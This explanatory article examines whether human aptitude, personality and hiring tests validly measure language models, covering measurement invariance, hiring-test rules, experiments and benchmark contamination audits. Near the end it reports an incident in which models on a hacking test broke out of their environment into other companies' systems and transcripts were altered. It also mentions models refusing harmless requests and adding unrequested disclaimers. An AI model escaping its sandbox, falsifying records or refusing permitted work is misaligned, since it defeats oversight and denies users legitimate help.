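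Researchers usually test for invariance by estimating the intercepts and loadings separately in each group and checking whether they differ. A single score from one model is not enough, because a loading describes how answers vary with the construct across many test takers. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what the group should be when the test takers are models. Researchers can run one model many times and treat the runs as a population, or they can treat each model as an individual. The second approach seems to give a large sample, since one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few base models. When Sühr and colleagues treated GPT-4, now an old model, as a population, it failed the invariance check on a personality questionnaire.

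### Differential prediction

Measurement invariance concerns the link between the construct and the score. An employer cares about the link between the score and the work. Anne Cleary studied that link in 1968, using admission test scores to predict the grades of Black and white students at three colleges. On her definition, a test is biased for a group if the forecasts for its members are consistently too low or too high. The comparison is between regression lines, which give the average performance at each test score:

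expected performance = *a*<sub>g</sub> + *b*<sub>g</sub>*T*

The subscript *g* again stands for the group. If the intercept *a* or the slope *b* differs between groups, the same score corresponds to different average performance depending on the group. Psychologists call this differential prediction.

We can put the example with *T* and *U* in this form. In people, the line is 0.3*T*. Now imagine many models whose scores center on *T* = +2 and *U* = −2, with the same spread as people and the same correlation of 0.4 between the two. Their average *U* at a given score is −2 + 0.4(*T* − 2). Putting that into the performance equation gives:

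expected performance of models = 0.3*T* − 1.4

The slope and the validity coefficient (0.30) are the same for humans and these models, but every forecast made from the human regression line is 1.4 standard deviations too high for the models. An employer could therefore use the test to pick which of two models would probably do the job better, but not to tell whether either could do it.

Measurement invariance can hold in this example, with every item on the test having the same intercept, loading and noise for models as for people. The lines still differ because performance also depends on *U*, which the test doesn't measure. Invariance alone therefore doesn't guarantee equal prediction.

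The same test score can predict different performance in two groups even when performance depends only on the tested ability. The psychometrician Roger Millsap analyzed this case in 1997, and ordinary measurement error is enough to cause it. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences. In a group that averages 0, a person who scores +2 probably had some good luck, so the best estimate of their true ability is 0.8 × 2 = +1.6. In a group that averages +2 with the same spread, a score of +2 is typical, and the best estimate is +2. At the same score, then, expected performance is higher in the higher-scoring group. This difference shrinks as the test becomes more reliable, so for models it probably matters less than a missing ability does.

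### What professional rules require

Employers often rely on validity evidence from a study done elsewhere instead of running their own. Psychologists and regulators have written rules for when that is sound. The rules cover decisions about people, not buying software, but they list the ways evidence from another setting can fail to carry over, and the same reasoning applies to a language model.

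The Department of Labor's *Uniform Guidelines* set three conditions for an employer to rely on a study done elsewhere that correlates test scores with job performance. The study must clearly demonstrate that the test is valid. Job analyses must show that workers in the job studied and in the employer's job perform substantially the same major work behaviors. The study must also examine fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the employer's labor market. The guidelines allow some leeway on fairness if the evidence is missing and the employer cannot yet collect it. Even an employer who meets all three conditions cannot rely on the study if other variables in it are likely to affect validity significantly.

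Under the guidelines, the people in the original study should also, as far as feasible, represent the candidates normally available for the job. If one group performs better or worse at work than its scores indicate, the employer may have to revise or replace the test, or change how it uses the scores. A test's reputation, its name, promotional literature and testimonials from sellers do not count as evidence of validity. By that rule, a benchmark with "reasoning" in its name would need the same evidence as any other.

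The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the broader rulebook, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Its Standard 1.4, as the California State Personnel Board reproduces it, requires anyone who uses a test in a way that nobody has validated to justify the new use, "collecting new evidence if necessary". SIOP revised its *Principles* to agree with the *Standards*. When employers rely on validity evidence from a study of another job, the *Principles* tell them to check that the study was sound and that the two jobs are comparable in content or requirements, and possibly also that the setting and the candidates are similar.

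The table applies these conditions to a model.

| Condition | When the candidate is a person | When the candidate is a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The original study is sound | Many studies exist for common tests | The same studies exist, all of them on people |
| The major work behaviors are the same | Job analyses of both jobs can establish this | The model may do only part of the job, so that part needs its own job analysis |
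| The study's sample represents the candidates | Often close enough | The sample contained no models |
| No group does better or worse at work than its scores indicate | Researchers can compare groups of employees | Someone would have to compare models and people who took the same test and did the same work |
| No other variable is likely to change validity much | Differences in experience or training may matter | Training on similar test items, different tools and instructions at work, and the lack of practice on the job may all matter |
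| The evidence is up to date | Employers review it when the job or labor market changes | Employers would also review it when the developer replaces the model |

The condition on the sample fails most clearly. Meta-analysis does not solve this problem, although the *Principles* accept it as a basis for generalizing validity. Schmidt and Hunter could estimate how much validity varied between firms and jobs because the studies they pooled covered many of both. All the test takers were human, so the pooled data contain no information about how validity changes when the test taker is a machine. The lower credibility value of 0.13 that Sackett's team gives for cognitive ability tests is a cautious figure for human workplaces, and the validity for language models could be lower.

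Under the guidelines, an employer with many branches can use a single validity study for all of them unless some variable is likely to affect validity significantly. The causal account gives specific reasons to expect that testing a model instead of a person is likely to affect it. In people, much of the correlation between test scores and job performance comes from learning on the job and from the way abilities go together, and a model may lack either. Anyone who wants to apply the human validity coefficient to a model should therefore show that the difference is harmless. If a condition fails, the model's score may still be useful, but the employer needs evidence from the new setting.

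A Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 concluded that the *Uniform Guidelines* are unlawful because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2026) then removed references to them from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related and rest on sound job analysis. The legal objection has little to do with measurement, and the conditions on job similarity and sampling remain statistically sound whatever the legal status of the *Guidelines*.

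### The charge of an ontological error

Sühr and colleagues object to the whole practice of reading models' scores on human tests as measures of human traits. They say researchers commit an "ontological error" when they give a test calibrated on people to something that isn't a person and treat the score as a measure of the same trait, without validating the test again for that use. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead.

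They argue in part that models fall outside the population a test was built for. Test developers choose the items and estimate the loadings using a defined group of people, such as English-speaking adults. The construct may not fit models either. Psychologists arrived at traits such as extraversion by studying people, who have bodies and social lives, and other traits may best describe how models differ from one another. If so, matching loadings would not be enough to show that the test's validity carries over to models.

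Sühr and colleagues also argue that a resemblance between human and model scores is often weak evidence. In their example, a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, human averages on the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66, close to the middle. Some items are reverse-scored, so a model that gives the same answer to every question can also land near the middle. A study might well find "human-like" averages in a model whether or not it had a personality. Similarly, if a new intelligence benchmark ranks models much as older ones do, all of them may be measuring something other than intelligence, such as the amount of computation used in training.

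Borsboom and colleagues (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Even showing that an attribute exists can take a long time. Psychologists proposed in the 1970s that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory, and it took decades of experiments to show that the two are connected but distinct.

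The argument is strong against anyone who reports a model's IQ, but it doesn't justify calling the mistake "ontological". Sühr and colleagues write that we cannot prove that language models lack personality and can only investigate whether the human model of personality fits their answers. The mistake is therefore to interpret the scores without enough evidence. The objection would be much weaker if researchers found the same intercepts and loadings in a suitable sample of models as in people, and if the scores predicted models' behavior as they predict people's.

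Their evidence of practical harm is also only suggestive. They argue that giving language models the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases an AI had made up, but they don't show that the lawyers had relied on an AI's bar exam result.

Researchers who move brain tests of consciousness to language models face a similar problem. In *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, van Rooyen (2026) argues that a test's designers justify each choice by a property of the system they designed it for. When the system changes, that justification no longer holds, even if the choice happens to be right for the new system. The paper separates what a test's result refers to from how often the procedure gives a wrong result, because researchers can measure the error rate even while they dispute what the result means.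 Using 12,000 simulated datasets in which responses varied smoothly, van Rooyen found that statistical models carried over unchanged from a brain test wrongly detected two distinct states 989 times, while a version adapted to language models never did.

An employer can make the same separation by counting how often models that pass a reasoning test go on to do bad work, even though it may be hard to settle whether a model has reasoning ability in the human sense. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin take a compatible position. They would measure AI systems and look for stable patterns in their behavior, without assuming that the systems have a human psychology. That approach avoids the error Sühr and colleagues describe, but it also gives up the human norms and validity coefficients, so researchers would have to establish afresh what each pattern predicts.

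### Work samples without traits

An employer can test a model without making any claim about its traits. If the job is writing customer letters, the employer can give the model some real cases and have experienced staff grade the results. The grades measure the quality of the letters directly, and a letter is equally useful to the customer whoever wrote it, so the employer doesn't have to ask whether the model has verbal ability or whether verbal ability is the same thing in a machine as in a person.

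This is the best reply to Sühr and colleagues, and it follows Wernimont and Campbell's 1968 distinction between signs and samples. Similarly, the Department of Labor's guidelines let an employer defend a test by its content if the test is a representative sample of the job, but not if it is presented as measuring a trait such as intelligence, aptitude or judgment. Sühr and colleagues' own argument allows for this reply, because they accept that benchmarks can rank models and criticize benchmarks only when people interpret the scores as measurements.

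The reply succeeds for the tasks in the sample, but the employer has a whole job to fill and must infer performance on the rest of it from performance on those tasks.

If an employer draws the test tasks at random from the work itself, it can use ordinary sampling theory to generalize from those tasks to the rest of the work. Suppose it picks 50 of last year's letters at random, and graders accept 45 of the model's versions. The model's estimated acceptance rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. The calculation would be the same for a person. Applying the estimate to next year's letters assumes that they will resemble last year's, that the model will have the same tools and instructions at work as in the test, and that its training data did not include the original letters.

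The tasks in a work sample are seldom drawn at random from the job. Campion's test for mechanics had four tasks, and a mechanic's job has many more. Employers can still infer how a person will do on the untested tasks, because someone who repairs the test gearbox well has probably repaired other machines, and can probably also follow a manual and notice an odd noise. Part of a work sample's validity in people therefore comes from things the employer did not test, just as *U* contributed to the validity of *T*. The validity of 0.33 that Roth and colleagues estimated for work samples also comes from people, and it may not hold for a model, which may be able to repair the gearbox and do little else.

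Without evidence linking performance on the sampled tasks to performance on the rest of the job, the employer can only set upper and lower limits on how much of the job the model would do acceptably. Suppose the sample represents the kinds of task that make up 60% of the job, and the model does 90% of those acceptably. If the employer knows nothing about the other 40%, the model could do anywhere from 54% to 94% of the whole job acceptably.

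The guidelines allow an employer to use a work sample that covers a single critical part of the job. This is sensible for people because the employer can partly infer their other abilities or check them by other means. It is too lenient for a language model because there is not yet any basis for inferring from its performance on one part how well it would do the rest.

Under the guidelines, a test should closely resemble the work in manner, setting and complexity as well as content, and the case for the test weakens as the two diverge. A letter-writing test usually supplies the facts, whereas at work someone has to find the order, notice that the customer has complained twice before, and decide whether a letter is the right response. Longer tasks also give errors more chances to accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will get through 20 steps without an error only about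 67% of the time, if the errors are independent and it doesn't catch them.

Rare, serious mistakes are the hardest to sample. If a model writes 50 letters without one, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, using the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an employer who sends 10,000 letters a year would send almost 600 with a serious mistake.

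## Experiments that give aptitude and personality tests to language models

Whether a test measures the same thing in a model as in a person is partly an empirical question, and since 2023 researchers have tried to answer it by giving models the tests. The results have been very different for ability tests and personality questionnaires.

### Number series and verbal reasoning

Many employers let applicants take ability tests at home with nobody watching. Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf (2024), in *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests*, wanted to know whether applicants could use a chatbot to cheat on such tests. In late 2023 they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two commercial tests that employers use to screen recent graduates. The verbal test has 24 items, each with a short passage and a statement that the test taker marks as true, false or "cannot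 say". The numerical test has 20 number series, each with a number missing. In a series such as 3, 4, 8, 10, 13, ?, every other number rises by five and the numbers between them rise by six, so the answer is 16. The researchers compared the models' scores with those of 38,896 applicants on the verbal test and 9,253 on the numerical test.

| Model | Verbal score (out of 24) | Percentile among applicants | Number series score (out of 20) | Percentile among applicants |
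|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.4 | 45th | 3.5 | 5th |
| GPT-4 | 19.5 | 95th | 6.3 | 12th |

If the two tests correlate 0.5 among applicants and scores follow a bell curve, only about 3 applicants in 1,000 would have a verbal score as far above their number series score as GPT-4's was. On the same assumptions, an employer who saw only GPT-4's verbal score would have expected a number series score near the 79th percentile.

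Scores also depended on how the researchers presented the questions. GPT-3.5 scored at the 9th percentile when given only the verbal question, and at the 63rd when the researchers added the test instructions and a worked example. Changing the number series to multiple choice and moving the gap to the end of each series raised the two models' average from the 8th percentile to the 29th, still far below their verbal results.

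Newer models no longer have this weakness at number series. Hickman and colleagues had thought that larger networks and more data might not improve the best models much further. OpenAI then released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Virginia Tech's announcement *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025), Hickman tried o1 on commercial tests for entry-level professional jobs and concluded that few, if any, unsupervised tests would remain safe from cheating. He called the improvement over GPT-4 impressive, but the announcement includes no scores.

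Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) report scores for a slightly different task in *The Idola Tribus of AI*. They showed five models the first five numbers of a series and asked for the rule in one sentence. Three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) explained about 99% or more of the regular series. On random series, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49, a model could succeed by saying that the series was random or by finding a rule that happened to fit. The same three models succeeded on only 52%, 43% and 31% of these series, and otherwise mostly offered rules that did not fit the numbers.

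The prompt's wording, "the regularity", implies that there is one. No people did the task for comparison, and they might also have invented rules if given the same instruction. But every series on a hiring test has a rule, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the model will notice when a column of sales figures has no pattern, which could matter in an analyst's job.

### Uneven profiles

Other experiments have found similar gaps between abilities. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted a standard intelligence test, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, for six models from 2024 and earlier. The models mostly scored above the 98th percentile of human norms in verbal comprehension and working memory. In perceptual reasoning, which involves completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from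 a picture, five of the six scored below the 1st percentile, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached the 10th.

The researchers wrote harder tests for newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Two of the tests used the same algebra about shapes on balanced scales, one in words and the other in pictures. Successive Gemini models came close to mastering the version in words but improved more slowly on the version in pictures. Weak algebra cannot explain this gap, so the comparison is more informative than the first. The models also improved little at spotting what was missing from an image. The new tests have no human norms, so they cannot show where a 2026 model would rank among applicants. The gap between the two algebra tests may also close with later models, as the gap in number series did with o1.

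The earlier argument about untested abilities depended on whether abilities correlate in models as they do in people. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *CogBattery*, for which they gave text versions of 13 tasks from cognitive psychology to 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If models' abilities were structured like people's, a model's results on some memory tasks, for example, should help predict its results on other memory tasks. The researchers grouped the tasks this way in advance, but the groupings predicted results no more reliably than random groupings of the same size.

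They also found human-like effects alongside errors that people seldom make. In one task, the test taker must respond whenever an item matches the one a set number of steps back. Models, like people, were fooled more often by near matches than by control items, but they also responded far more often than people did to ordinary items that matched nothing. For most models, stated confidence was also less accurate than people's at predicting which answers were right. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin had listed this among the weaknesses that a good task score can hide.

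However, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a general factor across benchmarks in 156 models, meaning that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The same models still failed at tasks that people find simple. This is possible because a general factor describes how models rank against one another, and a model's abilities can still be at different levels relative to people. An employer who applies human norms needs those levels to be the same, in addition to a general factor.

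### Situational judgment

A situational judgment test describes a problem at work, such as a quarrel between two colleagues, and asks the applicant to choose or rate possible responses. In 2024, Mittelstädt and colleagues found that some chatbots outperformed people on such a test. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports a similar result on five standard tests of emotional intelligence, a related kind of test. Six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, outperformed people on them. Virginia Tech also lists situational judgment tests among those on which models do well. These results show no sign of a weakness like the one GPT-4 had with number series.

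Scores on these tests are harder to interpret than scores on numerical tests. Employers use a person's answers to predict how that person will treat colleagues. That inference is uncertain even for people, since an applicant may know the tactful response and still lose their temper. A model that picks the best response from a list has shown that it can recognize a good response, but at work it would have to produce one without a list to choose from.

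### Items keyed in opposite directions

Employers also use personality questionnaires, which ask applicants how much they agree with statements about themselves. Because some people agree with almost anything, test developers include reverse-keyed items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. On a scale of neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset, an anxious person should agree with the forward-keyed item "I worry about things" and disagree with the reverse-keyed item "I keep my cool."

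Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. They flipped the scores on reverse-keyed items and subtracted them from the scores on forward-keyed items. The difference should be about zero for a consistent respondent, and it averaged near zero in about a million people. On a five-point scale, it was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's difference was higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

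Three old models are a small sample. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56, including versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, and compared them with 20,993 people who had taken the same 300-item questionnaire. Their model of an answer has two systematic parts. One is the trait, θ, and the other is a response bias, *b*, which pushes every answer toward the same end of the scale whatever the item says. If *m* is the midpoint of the scale, a respondent's expected averages are:

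forward-keyed items: θ + *b*

reverse-keyed items: 2*m* − θ + *b*

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Here are four invented respondents on a five-point scale, where *m* is 3.

| Respondent | θ | *b* | Average on forward-keyed items | Average on reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Calm person | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
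| Model that tends to agree | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| Model that tends to disagree | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Forward-keyed items alone cannot distinguish an anxious person from a model that tends to agree with any statement. If trait and bias are independent across respondents, the covariance of the average raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The correlation is therefore negative when respondents differ more in the trait than in the bias, and positive when the reverse is true.

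For each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people and between +0.61 and +0.81 in models. From these figures, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations were still +0.55 to +0.74 without them. Some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement, so eagerness to please does not explain the result.

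These percentages describe differences between models, not the size of the bias in any one of them. Even a modest bias would produce high percentages if models barely differed in the trait, and the models did cluster near the middle of the trait scale. Across the instruments that allowed the comparison, the bias averaged 0.48 in open-weight models and 0.23 in the ten proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found that GPT-5.4 mini's answers followed the direction of the items, though less strongly than people's. The model's raw answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items differed by 1.51 points on average, compared with 2.00 in people.

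Response bias can also make a test appear to measure a coherent trait when it doesn't. Psychologists usually check whether answers to the items on a scale are consistent, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, Meyer and colleagues found alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 for models, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, consistency between items fell to about zero. Instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had lower apparent consistency, and this relationship was almost perfect in models (a correlation of −0.95) but only moderate in people (−0.41).

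This casts doubt on a more favorable study. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four older models a survey about shopping on Amazon and concluded that the answers generally met the usual criteria for validity. All 13 items are worded in the same direction, such as "It is easy to understand product recommendations." To get varied answers, the researchers picked the first answer at random and then let the model see all earlier answers as it continued. A model that just kept its later answers in line with the first would produce much of the consistency they report.

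### Missing factors

Factor analysis checks more directly for measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the construct in the same way in both groups. It looks for sets of items whose answers rise and fall together. In people, the 60 items of the BFI-2, a Big Five questionnaire, fall into five distinct sets, one for each trait. To get enough variation from three models, Sühr and colleagues had each fill in the questionnaire 100 times under different conditions. In some conditions, the model had to play a different character each time. None of the models produced the five sets under any condition. GPT-4 showed only limited signs of treating forward- and reverse-keyed items as opposites.

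Dorner and the same three colleagues also reported these failures in a 2023 workshop paper, so that paper adds little independent evidence. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, notes that the five-factor model fitted their data badly even where Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable.

The result may mean that the models lack anything like human personality, or that they have stable dispositions this questionnaire does not capture. Many of the completed questionnaires also came from models playing roles, so they may show how well a model imitates a range of people but little about how models differ from one another.

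### Self-reports and behavior

Contreras tested the second explanation by writing a questionnaire for models about things they are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave 300 items to 25 models, 30 times each, and found five stable factors with alphas of at least 0.93. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate some of the replies on the same five factors.

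The questionnaire passed the internal checks but barely predicted the human ratings. The average correlation between a model's self-report and those ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, although self-reported verbosity was almost unrelated to how many words a model wrote. Unreliable ratings cannot fully explain the low correlations, because the ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 or more. With only 25 models, the estimates for individual qualities are rough.

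Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. On responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges might have concluded that it measured responsiveness.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They paired each questionnaire with a task that a user might give a model. For sexism, 17 models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods to Black and white users who were moving to the same city. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

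The questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). On their own, these correlations would be decent evidence of convergent validity, but the scores had weak positive or negative correlations with what the models did in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score and still wrote letters that emphasized women's warmth and generosity. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not.

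The study has only one task for each attribute, and a count of stereotyped words is a crude measure of sexism. A better measure might correlate more closely with the questionnaire. Even so, the negative correlations mean that an employer who chooses the model with the lowest sexism score on the questionnaire could get one that writes more stereotyped letters.

### Why ability tests are a separate case

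None of this by itself discredits ability tests. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so a model's habit of agreeing can be mistaken for a trait. On an ability test, the same habit lowers the score. If the three answers on Hickman's verbal test are about equally common, a model that always chose "true" would get about 8 of the 24 items right, whereas GPT-4 averaged 19.5. The number series test was open-ended, so it had no answer options to favor. Meyer and colleagues found response bias in behavioral tasks as well as questionnaires, but the behavioral tasks measured willingness to take risks, for instance by offering a choice between two gambles, so they had no right answers either.

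Ability tests have had less scrutiny of this kind, however. Hickman and colleagues tested two models, far too few to tell whether the items have the same intercepts and loadings in models as in people.

Even perfect invariance would show only that a score means the same thing for a model as for a person. These experiments did not measure job performance, so they cannot show whether a high-scoring model would be good at a job such as writing letters to customers, or whether a model that fails the checks, for instance with an incoherent neuroticism score, would be bad at it.

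## Audits for memorized and defective test items

A language model may do well on an ability test because it trained on the questions. Developers take much of their training text from the web, where people have posted many tests along with the answers. Employers had a milder version of this problem long before language models, because rejected applicants often reapply and take the same test again.

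### Retesting and coaching in people

In *Retesting in selection*, Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007) cite estimates that as many as 25% to 50% of applicants take a cognitive ability test more than once. They pooled 50 studies with 134,436 people and found that scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations on a retest, enough to move an average applicant from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The gain was larger when people also had coaching or when the second test was identical to the first.

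Writing a new version of a test reduces the gain from retaking it only if the questions differ in substance. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of software that writes test questions, reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake an identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate version. When the new questions differ only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as with identical ones.

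Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, studied 4,726 candidates for police jobs who took the same test again a year or more later. Their scores had risen by 0.34 standard deviations (2.6 points on a 100-point test) by the second attempt and by 0.76 (5.8 points) by the third. The pass mark was about 70%, so practice alone could be enough for a candidate who had narrowly failed to pass. Recruits who had needed more attempts also did slightly better in police training than others with the same ability scores. The researchers attribute this to persistence, which a model does not demonstrate by having been exposed to the test before.

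*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three reasons retest scores can rise: people's ability improves, something irrelevant such as nerves interferes less, or they pick up skills that help only on that test. Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, found signs that the test measured something different on retest. Among 941 candidates in a real selection setting, retest scores depended less on general ability and more on memory than first scores did, and they no longer predicted the criterion.

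That result is not typical. Retest scores have often predicted academic and job performance about as well as first scores, or somewhat better. So having taken a test before doesn't always make a person's score less predictive, and much depends on what they learned from it. Leaked questions are the worst case, because an applicant can memorize the answers and learn nothing else.

### How answers reach a model

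Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five ways a model can get help with an answer:

- The test item itself is in the training data, perhaps reworded or translated.
- The document from which someone wrote the item is in the training data.
- The item asks for a prediction, and the training data include what happened.
- The item is new, but the training data contain so many of the same type that the model can follow a familiar pattern.
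- The model finds the answer during the test, for example on the web.

Keeping a test private prevents only direct exposure to its items. If a hospital wrote a private clinical genetics test from published case reports, a model trained on those reports might still recall the diagnoses. Angulo and colleagues reviewed 41 model reports and evaluation papers and found none that addressed all five routes, although their two coders often disagreed about how to classify a document.

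On this account, prior access to test items is a problem only if it lets the model reach the score through something other than the ability the test is supposed to measure. This qualification matters for hiring tests because some of them are supposed to measure what a person remembers.

### Methods of detection

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) did this for 24 benchmarks by cutting each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counting how many appear in a large body of web text. An item counts as "clean" if fewer than 20% of its strings appear and "dirty" if at least 80% do. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that this method misses paraphrases, which still raise scores. In one experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, training on reworded test items lifted a fairly small model to GPT-4's level. Most developers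 keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to search the web instead, where a match shows only that a model could have seen the item.

Auditors can also reword the items and see whether accuracy falls. A fall suggests that the model relied on the original wording, but the new wording may be harder to understand or may have changed the correct answer. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still have memorized the solution, much as people keep most of their retest advantage when only the surface details of a question change.

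Fresh items of the same kind are a stronger check, because the model cannot have seen them. The comparison works only if the new items are as difficult as the old ones, which researchers usually have to check by trying both sets on people first. The model may still have seen the source documents and the general pattern. Angulo and colleagues cite work in which models that scored well on new word problems often failed after researchers changed the names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause.

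Another method is to hide part of an item and ask the model to fill it in. A model that reproduces a long and arbitrary passage word for word has almost certainly seen the item before. Filling in a single missing word is much weaker evidence, since the model may be able to infer the word from the rest of the sentence. A model that cannot recite an item may still have learned the answer from it.

Researchers also compare a model's results on items published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Worse results on the later items suggest contamination, but *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes that vocabulary, topics and style also change over time.

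Comparing a model's accuracy on material from before and after its training cutoff can also miss contamination, as Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time*. They had a model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models did about 2 percentage points better, on average, on questions from papers published after their cutoff. But on fill-in-the-blank questions copied from paper abstracts, accuracy was 0.7 to 5.3 points lower after the cutoff. Similarly, earlier researchers had seen a clear decline after the cutoff on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but the decline was no longer clear once a model had reworded the problems and left the solutions unchanged.

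Statistical detectors check for subtler signs, such as a model assigning unusually high probability to the text of a benchmark. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three of them on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. One detector raised false alarms when the comparison text differed in style from the benchmark. Another needed far more text than a benchmark contains.

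A finding of "no evidence of contamination" may therefore mean only that the audit was weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest share of seen items that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (*e*√*m*)

Here *m* is the number of items, and *e* is the average difference between seen and unseen items on the detector's score, in standard deviations. If *e* is 0.5, an audit of 500 items can usually detect contamination once the model has seen about 22% of them. With 24 items, the length of the verbal test that Hickman and colleagues gave to GPT-4, the model would need to have seen about 100% of them. These figures are rough because Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small audits, but an employer clearly cannot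 expect much from such a detector on a short hiring test.

None of these methods detects answers that an agent finds during the test. Someone has to read the log of the agent's actions to catch those, and even the log may not be enough. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of the test environment and into other companies' systems. Investigators later found that the transcripts had been altered.

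### MMLU

MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) audited it in March 2026 using three of these methods and six models, including GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B.

They first searched the web for 513 of the questions, nine per subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, and 13.8% of the questions met both conditions. They estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points overall, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, so it is more an assumption about the size of the effect than a measurement.

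The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from six subjects in two ways. One version paraphrased the question, and the other replaced key names with descriptions.

| | Original | Paraphrased | Names replaced by descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |

The average drop with descriptions was 7.0 points. In law it was 19.8 points, from 63.5% to 43.7%, but there were only about 17 law questions, so the drop amounts to a little over three questions per model. Reddy M and Karmakar link the drop in law to heavy contamination, yet law is not among the 15 most contaminated subjects in their own web search. Their results by subject also imply an average drop of 11.5 points, not 7.0, and they do not explain the difference.

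GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, did no worse on them than on the originals. It may have memorized less than the other models, or its own wording may have been easy for it to process. Without checking that people find the two versions equally difficult, we can't tell how much of the drop in scores is due to memorization.

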